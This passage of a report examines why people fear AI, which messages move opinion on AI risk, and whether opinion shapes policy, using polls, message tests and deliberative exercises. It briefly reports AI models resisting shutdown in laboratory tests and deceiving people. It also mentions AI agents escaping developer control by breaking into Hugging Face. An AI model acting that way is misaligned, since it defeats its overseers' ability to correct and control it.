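That experiment randomized the proposals, but not the participants' fears, politics or experience of AI. Almost none of the research on why people worry randomizes these factors either, so the findings in the rest of this section are correlations, except where an experiment is mentioned.

The best-known theory of how people judge risks comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who asked people from the 1970s onwards to rate dozens of hazards. Their judgments depended mainly on two groups of qualities. The first, which he called dread, is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed without consent a hazard seems. The second is how new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science it seems. In results he published in 1987, college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it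 twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths, but the students also considered how bad a single accident could be.

A superintelligence that escapes its makers' control would score high on almost all of these qualities, which may be why people who have never encountered a harmful AI can still fear one. Lundgren and Tallberg's study offers some support for this, since participants who found AI's consequences unpredictable, or expected AI to affect them personally, more strongly preferred safety over innovation. But people who already dislike AI may call it unpredictable for that reason.

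Novelty also explains less of the concern than one would expect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, concern should have fallen as chatbots became common, but Pew's figures show no such fall. This could be because AI keeps changing, so people never get used to it. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about human misuse, the more familiar danger.

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others tried to explain why some small accidents cause an uproar while larger dangers pass almost unnoticed. Few people witness a hazard. Most hear about it from journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, who each pass on some details and drop others. The public response can lead to lawsuits, new rules and lost sales, which become news in turn. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time but badly damaged the American nuclear industry. The same process can also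 lead people to forget a serious danger when it gets little coverage.

A Swiss survey, *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), fits this account. It was planned as a study of how far people would accept AI in decisions about other people, and ChatGPT happened to come out between its two waves. The first wave surveyed 1,514 residents in January and February 2022, and the second surveyed 1,488 in July and August 2023. Each time, participants read the same short definition of AI, then judged seven situations in which a computer might decide something or help a person decide it.

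| Averaged over the situations | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is "not acceptable at all" | 23% | 30% |
| Only humans should decide | 18% | 26% |

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations, and differences by gender, education and language region widened. AI's share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled during the boom, and members of parliament raised the subject far more often, much as Kasperson's theory would predict.

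The survey can't show that the coverage, or even ChatGPT itself, caused the fall. It had no comparison group, and much else happened in those seventeen months, including the pause letter and the extinction statement. Some participants may also have tried ChatGPT, caught it inventing facts, and concluded that it should not decide who gets a loan. Their own experience, rather than the coverage, would then have changed their minds.

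Researchers have studied the media's role less than its importance would suggest. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. They describe opinions on AI as typically shaped by the prevailing media and political narratives. Yet only about eight of the studies (3.2%) analysed news coverage, and 12.4% were survey experiments. Nearly 60% were surveys, which can show that heavy news readers are more worried but not whether the news caused their worry. The reviewers were also surprised to find almost no empirical work on attitudes to artificial general intelligence, the subject of most of the warnings.

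### Party identity and trusted leaders

The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that are normal among those they respect, because a person can be wrong about the climate without suffering for it, but would suffer a great deal if she disagreed with all her friends. In an experiment published in 2009, he and his colleagues gave some Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. People with different cultural values held similar views of nanotechnology if they hadn't received the information, but their views differed more if they had.

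Until recently, views on AI did not divide consistently along party lines. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that AI was "not a polarized issue", although supporters of different parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. Polls from 2026 show a partisan gap in the opposite direction from one in 2023.

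| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI poses risks to civilization | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |

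The first row comes from Business Insider, which reported that Evangelical Christians were also among the most worried. The YouGov figures are from *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Each row is about a different question, so the table can't show whether the gap grew or shrank. But the direction of the gap did change, and a fixed conservative or liberal attitude to technology cannot explain that.

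Voters may have followed their leaders on AI risk. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people have no settled opinion on most issues and take one from politicians they trust. The public moves with the leaders of both parties when they agree and splits when they disagree, starting with the people who follow politics most closely. President Trump has spent 2026 promising that America will win at "super intelligence", so a Republican who trusts him has a reason to worry less about AI.

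The same figures could also be explained by distrust of the government, since people may feel less safe when they distrust whoever is in charge of the response. In both 2023, under a Democratic president, and 2026, under a Republican one, voters of the party out of power were more afraid of AI. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president, whereas Kahan's theory implies that it will become entrenched once worry about AI becomes part of being a Democrat. The polls so far don't show which explanation is right. An experiment in which only some participants learn a leader's position before they answer would provide better evidence.

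Neither US party currently has much authority to guide public opinion on AI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 49% of adults answered "neither" when asked which party would handle AI better, the highest share for any of the thirteen subjects in the poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither could be trusted. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which also surveyed Americans in 2026, concluded that concern was bipartisan and the public was "waiting to see what politicians will do".

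### Stories and personal experience

Films about AI appeared long before political parties took positions on it. Stories can make it easy to picture a machine turning on its makers, and events that are easy to picture seem more likely. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal looked for signs of this influence in a survey of about 1,000 British adults, published in 2019. When asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The researchers also described eight familiar storylines about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of them, one in which AI makes life easier and one in which it makes life longer.

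The robots in the answers probably came from fiction, since few people in Britain had encountered one. It is much less clear that fiction caused the fear. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films with machine villains, and screenwriters choose plots they expect to frighten audiences. What people picture may also matter more than how afraid they are, because someone who expects a robot soldier might not recognise a danger that looks like a helpful office program.

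Most people can now compare the stories they hear about AI with AI products they can use themselves. According to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that 40% of Americans used AI regularly, including 50% of college graduates and 34% of people without degrees. In the same poll, 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in an earlier poll. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll had also found that use of AI was rising while views of it were becoming more negative. Even the heaviest users in Navigator's survey wanted more regulation.

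The pattern also appears between countries. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Averages for whole countries can't show whether using AI makes people afraid of it. The following figures are invented.

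| | Daily users | Worried users | Worried non-users | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Country B | 20% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

In this invented example, Country A has more AI users and more worry than the other country, yet users worry less than non-users in both. Something else about Country A, perhaps its newspapers or its office jobs, makes everyone there more worried. Earlier studies that Baumann and colleagues cite fit the pattern among users, since they found that people who are more familiar with AI tend to accept it more.

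Familiarity with AI does not seem to reassure young adults. Gallup and Bentley University found that American attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and that the change was especially pronounced among the young, who became more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs. A person can like a chatbot and still expect it to take the job she was hoping to get, and she may be worried because using it has shown her how well it works.

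### Trust in companies and government

People can't inspect a frontier model, so they have to judge the organisations that build and oversee it. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. Nearly three in four said that technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Navigator's respondents would rather leave regulation to independent experts from outside the industry and the government.

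In the seven-country survey, support for regulating AI was significantly connected with perceived risk, but not with trust in technology firms, trust in government or political ideology. The result for technology firms is surprising, since distrust of companies would seem likely to make people want regulation. Support may have been so high everywhere that there was little variation for trust to explain. Or people who trust a company may still want rules for its competitors.

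Trust may matter more when people decide whether to accept a particular use of AI. Biały and colleagues suggest that a patient may trust an AI diagnosis because she trusts the hospital, whatever she thinks of the software. They also complain that researchers use "trust" for everything from a program's reliability to confidence in a ministry. The studies they reviewed used the word more than 100 times on average, but only about a tenth were mainly about trust.

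Politics and opinions of existing rules counted for more in Germany. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which a polling company had carried out for the federal government in June 2023. They used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. Each question is a point on the map, and an arrow between two points means that the answer to the second depends on the answer to the first. The probability of a whole set of answers is then a product:

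P(all answers) = P(answer 1, given the answers that point to it) × P(answer 2, given the answers that point to it) × …

Suppose that interest in AI makes people more likely to search for information, and that searching makes them more likely to hear about the EU's AI regulation. If 60% of interested people search and 20% of the others do, and if 70% of searchers and 30% of non-searchers have heard of the regulation, then 54% of interested people will have heard of it (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%), compared with 38% of the others. In such a network, interest affects awareness only through searching, so once we know whether someone has searched, knowing her interest doesn't help us predict whether she has heard of the regulation. These numbers are invented, but the German analysis found that awareness of the regulation depended mainly on interest and information-seeking.

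Germans' support for legal requirements depended mainly on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and on which parties they favoured. So a campaign that only made them aware of the regulation might not have increased their support for it.

The arrows do not prove causation. Cremaschi and colleagues reasonably barred any arrow from an opinion about AI to a person's politics, so their method could not detect whether fear of AI changes votes. The link with adequacy may also be partly a matter of definition, because someone who says that the rules are not strict enough has already said that she wants rules.

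### Whether knowledge brings people closer to the experts

Scientists often assume that people fear a technology because they don't understand it, and that explaining it will change their minds. Researchers call this the deficit model. It can be tested for AI, because practitioners are more optimistic than everybody else. If ignorance explains the gap, laypeople who know more about AI should be more optimistic than those who know less.

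In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that the experts were significantly more hopeful than the public about AI's effects, particularly on medical care, the economy and education. Loakman and Lin ran their own survey in 2025 of 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe.

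| | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Against training AI on copyrighted work without consent | 64% | 90% |
| In favour of it | 31% | 4% |
| Strongly believe that AI cannot be creative | 32% | 74% |

They recruited participants through university email lists, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, so the percentages do not describe any national population. The first two rows are also a poor example of ignorance, because an illustrator may understand how a company trained its model on her drawings and object for that reason. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners have a financial interest in the opposite answer.

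How much people seem to know about AI depends on what pollsters ask. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mainly American and British research, found that awareness was rising but uneven. A 2020 Australian study cited by Loakman and Lin found that most participants had a sufficient working understanding of AI, even when they said they knew little. People are less familiar with what the newest systems can do. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults judged correctly whether AI can deceive people, and even fewer knew whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Three in five got a middling score on the whole test.

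These gaps matter because people who don't know that models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests will find warnings about loss of control hard to believe. In that poll, people with high scores were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and sponsored the test, so the questions may have favoured alarming facts. People who scored well on a quiz about AI in cancer screening might have been less likely to see the risks as a reason to stop.

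The seven-country survey is less open to that objection, and it also found that support for regulating AI increased with knowledge of AI, as well as with education and income. But when participants had to choose between proposals, highly educated people, high earners and professionals favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that familiarity with AI and negative feeling about it have risen together in the United States. The title implies that one causes the other, but two national averages can rise in the same years without either affecting the other.

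Kahan's research on climate change suggests why knowledge doesn't affect everyone's views in the same way. In a 2012 study of American adults, he and his colleagues found that people with more scientific knowledge and better numerical skills were more divided over climate change, though no more worried about it on the whole. They were more divided because people who are good at reasoning are also good at defending what their group believes. AI has not yet divided the political parties as much, and teaching the public about it may be easier before it does.

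The deficit model also assumes that experts agree, but they don't agree about AI. Hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be an ordinary technology that spreads slowly. Someone who learned everything both sides know would still have to decide which to believe.

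## Which messages change minds

Campaigners may have only a headline, or two minutes on a doorstep, to talk about AI risk. They disagree about whether to focus on extinction or on everyday concerns such as jobs and children. Several organisations have tested this since late 2025. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things. People can like a message without being persuaded by it, or be persuaded without acting.

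### Which message people prefer

A message test by Trippenbach and colleagues is the best-known evidence against talking about extinction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 American participants each saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

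Researchers call this method best-worst choice. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. As an invented example, suppose 100 people see the same four messages.

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
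| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Mental health | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

The scores always add up to zero, because every "best" adds a point and every "worst" takes one away. The scores of −0.40 for extinction and +0.30 for jobs therefore show how the four messages compare with each other, not whether any of them would make people phone their representatives.

The most popular message may also be the least persuasive. In a hypothetical case, readers find the jobs message compelling, but it mostly repeats what they already think, and their support for regulation rises from 66% to 67%. The extinction message seems far-fetched to most readers but alarms a few who had never considered the idea, and support rises from 66% to 72%. A best-worst test would still rank the jobs message first, and only a randomised experiment would detect the extinction message's larger effect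 on support.

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, extinction came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it did worst in every group. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants, and those about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34.

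Three messages are also a small sample for a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, because participants chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. One clumsily worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's score in the same way.

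Messages about jobs did best, but people in focus groups, though they cared deeply about their work, rarely saw a threat to it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be the more useful theme for campaigners. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting activity.

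### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, used a stronger design. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. The lab had preregistered the trial, recording its plans before it collected the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

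Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest. The scores are relative, so the score for extinction does not mean that 14% of readers were ready to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came last in two studies that used different methods in different countries, which is a stronger argument against leading with it than either result alone. Their findings differ much more on which message should replace it. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London protest, adds another possible message from Social Change Lab's research, and the Seismic Foundation's survey in five countries adds one more.

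| What the researchers measured | What came out ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The most compelling message | Jobs | Trippenbach and colleagues |
| Concern about AI's effects | Relationships (60%), just ahead of jobs (57%) | Seismic Foundation's survey |
| What makes people see AI as a threat | Autonomous weapons | Social Change Lab |
| Willingness to act | Environmental harm | Social Change Lab |

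People can evidently see autonomous weapons as the greatest threat and still be more willing to take action over a data centre. They know where the data centre is and can write to the local planning committee, but few know whom to contact about autonomous weapons.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the March trial. Participants were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening and on harms to people they felt responsible for. These are correlations, since nobody can randomly assign participants to be angry, and people who were already politically active may anger more easily. The news also matters. Child safety came up much more often in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexualised images of real people, peaked.

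*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's Manifund proposal for tests of this kind, requested $52,750 and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's funders of the past year. Preregistration offers some protection against bias, but someone without climate donors should repeat any result that puts environmental harm first. Such tests also need large samples. The proposal budgeted for about 1,600 participants and eight versions of the text, or 200 people per version. If a quarter of people sign a petition, two groups of that size can differ by eight percentage points by chance.

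A mobilising message can still lead to the wrong law. Someone who is angry about a data centre's water use will probably ask for limits on water, which would not require anyone to test the models running inside. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that outrage over chatbots and suicide will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also help to prevent catastrophes, but they concede that it could produce only age limits and warning labels. A campaigner who starts with harm to children eventually has to connect it to frontier models, and neither of these studies tested whether audiences accept that connection.

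### Moving from present harms to future ones

Engagious, a research firm, studied that step in focus groups on four days in July and August 2026. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, so the researchers could see which sentences appealed to them and which put them off.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends an order that worked with all four. The speaker begins with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then describes an AI system that has already escaped its developers' control. She then turns to possible catastrophes and finishes with specific rules that would help.

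The firm had not planned the second step. In the July script, the case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After more details emerged about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, the firm used that story in the August script instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing the future dangers as fearmongering.

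This fits an argument that Trippenbach and colleagues make about nuclear weapons. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, stirred up the public, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that people turn away from messages about mass death. They explain that nuclear war was not abstract to viewers in 1983, who knew about Hiroshima, and that millions of people could remember bombed cities. They think extinction messages about AI are weak partly because people lack a personal reference point like this, and partly because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. They have no direct experimental evidence that either mechanism operates for AI. But if the missing reference point is the main obstacle, their ranking from October 2025 may already be out of date, because the break-in gave people one.

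The focus groups are still weak evidence for this. Engagious names no sponsor and doesn't give the number of participants. It also changed several parts of the script together. In the August version, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, and people in a focus group influence one another. A randomised test of the same script with and without the Hugging Face story would be cheap and would show whether the story helps.

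The July groups produced another finding that may matter more to campaigners. Participants supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe:

- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy;
- compulsory incident reports;
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- tighter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
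- more say for citizens over data centres.

If larger studies confirm this, campaigners can argue for incident reports and safety tests without mentioning extinction. They would still need to mention it when arguing for a worldwide halt, which concerns about jobs and privacy alone would hardly justify.

Conservatives accepted these specific rules more readily than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Engagious also played an optimistic script about AI's benefits and found its arguments weak. The industry might write a better one, so this was a poor test of how well the safety message would hold up against real opposition.

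### An evening at Harvard

The extinction message did much better in a lecture hall. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author, argued its case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections collected from colleagues. One was that language models may be easier to keep in line with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience had the last 13 minutes.

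Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after. The main question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. (The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that exaggerates the shift, because participants chose between seven broad ranges and a move to the next one could count as 20 points.)

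This is unlikely to be luck. If the 35 people who changed their answer had been equally likely to move either way, 29 or more would have moved up in only about one in 17,000 such events. But we can't tell from this whether they were responding to the arguments, the mood in the room or a sense of what the organisers hoped to hear. A control group would have helped. Kestin and Soares could, for instance, have held the talk twice, a month apart, randomly split the people who wanted to come between the two dates, and surveyed both halves after the first talk.

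The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although they were not told to assume that companies would be unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The talk moved this audience by six points, but it might move a random group of voters more, because they have heard less about the subject, or not at all, because they would not attend.

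Forty people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points. It would be even lower if some of them left because Soares had put them off.

The most interesting result is the difference between newcomers and experts.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
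|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One would expect this if the arguments themselves changed people's minds, since people who already knew them had less to learn. But the top row depends on nine people who changed their views, and the bottom row on two. Participants also reported their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those surprised by the talk may have concluded that they had known little. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts got more out of the objections than newcomers did. If so, newcomers shifted partly because they could not yet judge the objections.

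One of the two researchers was the speaker, and the other was the moderator. They acknowledge this, as well as self-selection and social pressure, but there was also a book to promote, so independent researchers should repeat the study.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that campaigns on the subject, had already used a similar design in an early study published in 2023. It asked American and Dutch participants what might cause human extinction, before and after showing them news articles or videos about extinction from AI. More of them named AI afterwards. This is hardly surprising, because participants could guess from the material and the repeated question what the researchers were looking for.

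The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are more reliable because they had a control group, and there too messages about extinction made the danger seem greater. Talk of extinction therefore seems to convince some people that the danger is real, but it seems to be worse than other subjects at getting people to act.

### How long the effect lasts

Kestin and Soares asked both sets of questions on the same evening, so their results don't show whether any change in opinion lasted. A campaign needs people to stay worried until an election or a vote in parliament, which may be months away. The best evidence on whether changes in opinion last that long comes from research on other topics.

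*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT made people less sceptical about climate change. In one, about 36% of the effect was left after a month. In the other, nothing was left after two weeks. Even the better of these figures is discouraging. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, 13% would remain after two months and 5% after three, so a conversation in early August would count for almost nothing in November. (Effects often fade fast at first and then level off, so this may be too gloomy.)

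The effects of television advertising can fade even faster. In 2006, political scientists persuaded the campaign of Texas's governor to randomise when and where it first ran its advertisements. The advertisements strongly swayed voters, but the effect had largely gone within about a week.

Other effects have lasted. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking with an AI model weakened belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, with no sign of fading after two months. In both studies people had to think about their own reasons and reply, which may have helped, but participants in the climate studies also had conversations. These results don't show how long the effect of a warning about AI would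 last, so campaigners should probably assume they will have to repeat it.

An opponent's reply can also undo a message. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis described an experiment in which students heard a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union was years away from producing atomic bombs in large numbers. Some heard only the arguments for this view, while others also heard the main objections. At first both versions worked about equally well. A week later, some students from each group heard a talk that argued the opposite. Hardly any of those who had heard only one side still held the original view, but most of those who had heard the objections did.

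AI companies can afford to make sure that voters hear their reply. That favours two-sided events like the one at Harvard, even if a one-sided speech would have moved the audience further that night. It also gives campaigners a practical reason to be honest about the doubts.

### From agreement to action

*UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that the public "has already made up its mind on AI". American polls show similar majorities for regulation. If the report is right, campaigners have less need to change people's opinions than to get people to act on the opinions they already have. A message that changes opinions may be bad at prompting action, and vice versa.

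Social Change Lab faced this problem when it tested messages about the right to protest. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial in which 3,493 British adults read either a text with one of five framings or an unrelated text. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust funded the trial. The researchers wrote more than 30 texts for each framing, so one badly written sentence could not ruin the result for a whole framing, as it could in the Seismic Foundation's test.

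All five framings made people more favourable towards protest rights, and three made them more willing to act. But only one increased the number who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament. That framing gave examples of successful protests, such as one that kept a hospital's emergency department open. It raised clicks by two percentage points but had the smallest effect on attitudes. The framing with the largest effect on attitudes described companies that use the courts to shut down protest, and it worked mainly by making people angry. A researcher who had measured only attitudes would have recommended that framing for a petition, even though it did not increase clicks.

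This is a reason to be cautious about the lab's AI trial, whose index also measures willingness to act. The extinction message may deserve its low score, but what people say they would do is only a rough guide to what they do. Even people who click usually still have to enter a name and an email address on another page to sign a petition. The effects are also small. If a million people read the successful text, about 20,000 more would click.

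The protest trial suggests a message that was not tested in the AI studies described here. Before asking people for help, a campaigner could tell them that ordinary citizens had already won something, such as stopping a data centre or getting a politician to sign a statement. This might work particularly well in warnings about extinction, because a danger that would kill everyone gives readers little reason to think their own signature matters. This is still a guess, because the protest trial was about another subject.

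Attendance at protests measures action more directly, but it is hard to attribute to a particular message. The London march that Transformer covered in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. PauseAI organised the march with a new group, Pull the Plug, and the speakers covered corporate power and the creative industries as well as extinction. The broader message may have attracted the larger crowd, but each organisation also brought its own supporters, and a group that coordinated protests against data centres that weekend backed the march.

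### Why professionals guess badly

Many of the strategies in this debate rest on the instincts of experienced people. MIRI thinks bluntness works, while others are sure that messages must start with jobs. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues tested such instincts in a 2024 study. They measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in large randomised experiments, then asked more than 1,500 people who work in politics to predict which messages had persuaded the public. The professionals did barely better than chance, and no better than members of the public.

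Even careful professionals get little chance to improve. A campaigner sees which leaflet her colleagues admire and whether her side wins, but she almost never learns what would have happened with a different leaflet. Engagious did get such a chance, and the result surprised it. It had expected that credibility on present harms would be enough to introduce catastrophic ones, but listeners also needed a real incident.

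General rules about messages also tend to apply poorly in new settings. Another group of political scientists analysed more than 600 advertisements that American campaigns had tested during the 2018 and 2020 elections. Some advertisements were clearly better than others, but hardly any feature, such as a positive or negative tone, predicted success in both years. Advice to "always lead with jobs" is therefore doubtful, even if jobs did win in October 2025. A campaign that can afford advertising can usually afford to test several versions on random groups first, and to test again after the next big news story.

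### What people conclude after a discussion

In a message test, someone has already decided what participants should come to believe, which the organisers of a deliberation try to avoid. They recruit a cross-section of the public, give participants balanced information, let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups, and then ask what they think. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants answer the same questions before and after deliberating, so the organisers can see which views changed.

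In 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one of the largest exercises of this kind on AI, bringing together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. After the discussions, majorities in all four countries thought that AI had had a positive effect. Most participants would let chatbots behave like humans and use earlier conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it. The agenda did not include extinction, which is unsurprising given that Meta makes chatbots and helped to set the subject.

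In several British projects, people have discussed AI in public services. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* (2025) describes discussions in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton about when AI serves the public good. Uses such as facial recognition in policing and AI in social care provoked some of the strongest or most divided reactions. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, commissioned workshops in which groups of seven or eight people discussed AI in health, education, policing and energy, and then the safeguards they would want.

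The most specific exercise concerned a single program, Consult, which the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built to sort the public's replies to government consultations. The innovation charity Nesta asked 140 members of the public to assess it, and 60% felt positive about it, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness*. With so few participants, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower. But Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) also sets out the safeguards that participants wanted and includes a response from the developer, which is more than most opinion polls provide.

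People in these discussions mostly accepted some uses of AI on certain conditions and objected to others, rather than ending up for or against AI as a whole. This could mean that the public would reject a general pause after hearing both sides. It could also result from the questions asked, because people asked how the government should use a program have little chance to say that nobody should build its successors.

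A small panel in 2023 came closer to showing what an informed public wants. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, recruited 11 members of the public to follow the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, but a larger panel could hear Soares and Arvind Narayanan argue their cases, question them for a weekend and vote on a pause. That vote would be better evidence of informed public opinion than any poll or message test so far.

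Pull the Plug would go further by having citizens' assemblies make legally binding decisions about how AI is developed. Campaigners on climate and economics have asked for similar assemblies but have rarely made much progress. The proposal is also risky for people who want a pause, because an assembly that hears both sides may decide against one.

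## Whether public opinion changes policy on other issues

Governments almost never let citizens' assemblies make binding laws, so campaigners need elected officials to respond to public opinion. Political scientists have measured this responsiveness on hundreds of other issues, from defence spending to bullying in schools. Policy matches majority opinion fairly often, but it is much harder to show that majority opinion caused the policy.

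### Why a match does not prove influence

Suppose a legislature considers 100 proposals. Most voters and most wealthy people want the same outcome on 80 of them and opposite outcomes on the other 20. The legislators care only about the wealthy and always do what most wealthy people want.

| | Proposals | Wealthy get their way | Most voters get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups want the same outcome | 80 | 80 | 80 |
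| The groups want opposite outcomes | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 80 |

A researcher who looked only at voters would find that they got their way 80% of the time. She would have to look at the 20 disputed proposals to discover that voters had no influence.

### How often policy follows opinion

Studying changes in opinion can bring us closer to the cause. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) found 357 significant changes in Americans' answers to poll questions repeated between 1935 and 1979, then checked whether policy had changed about a year later. In roughly a third of cases it had not. When policy had changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, compared with about half expected by chance. Policy matched opinion most closely when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro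 concluded that opinion often does cause policy, and that it affects policy more than policy affects opinion.

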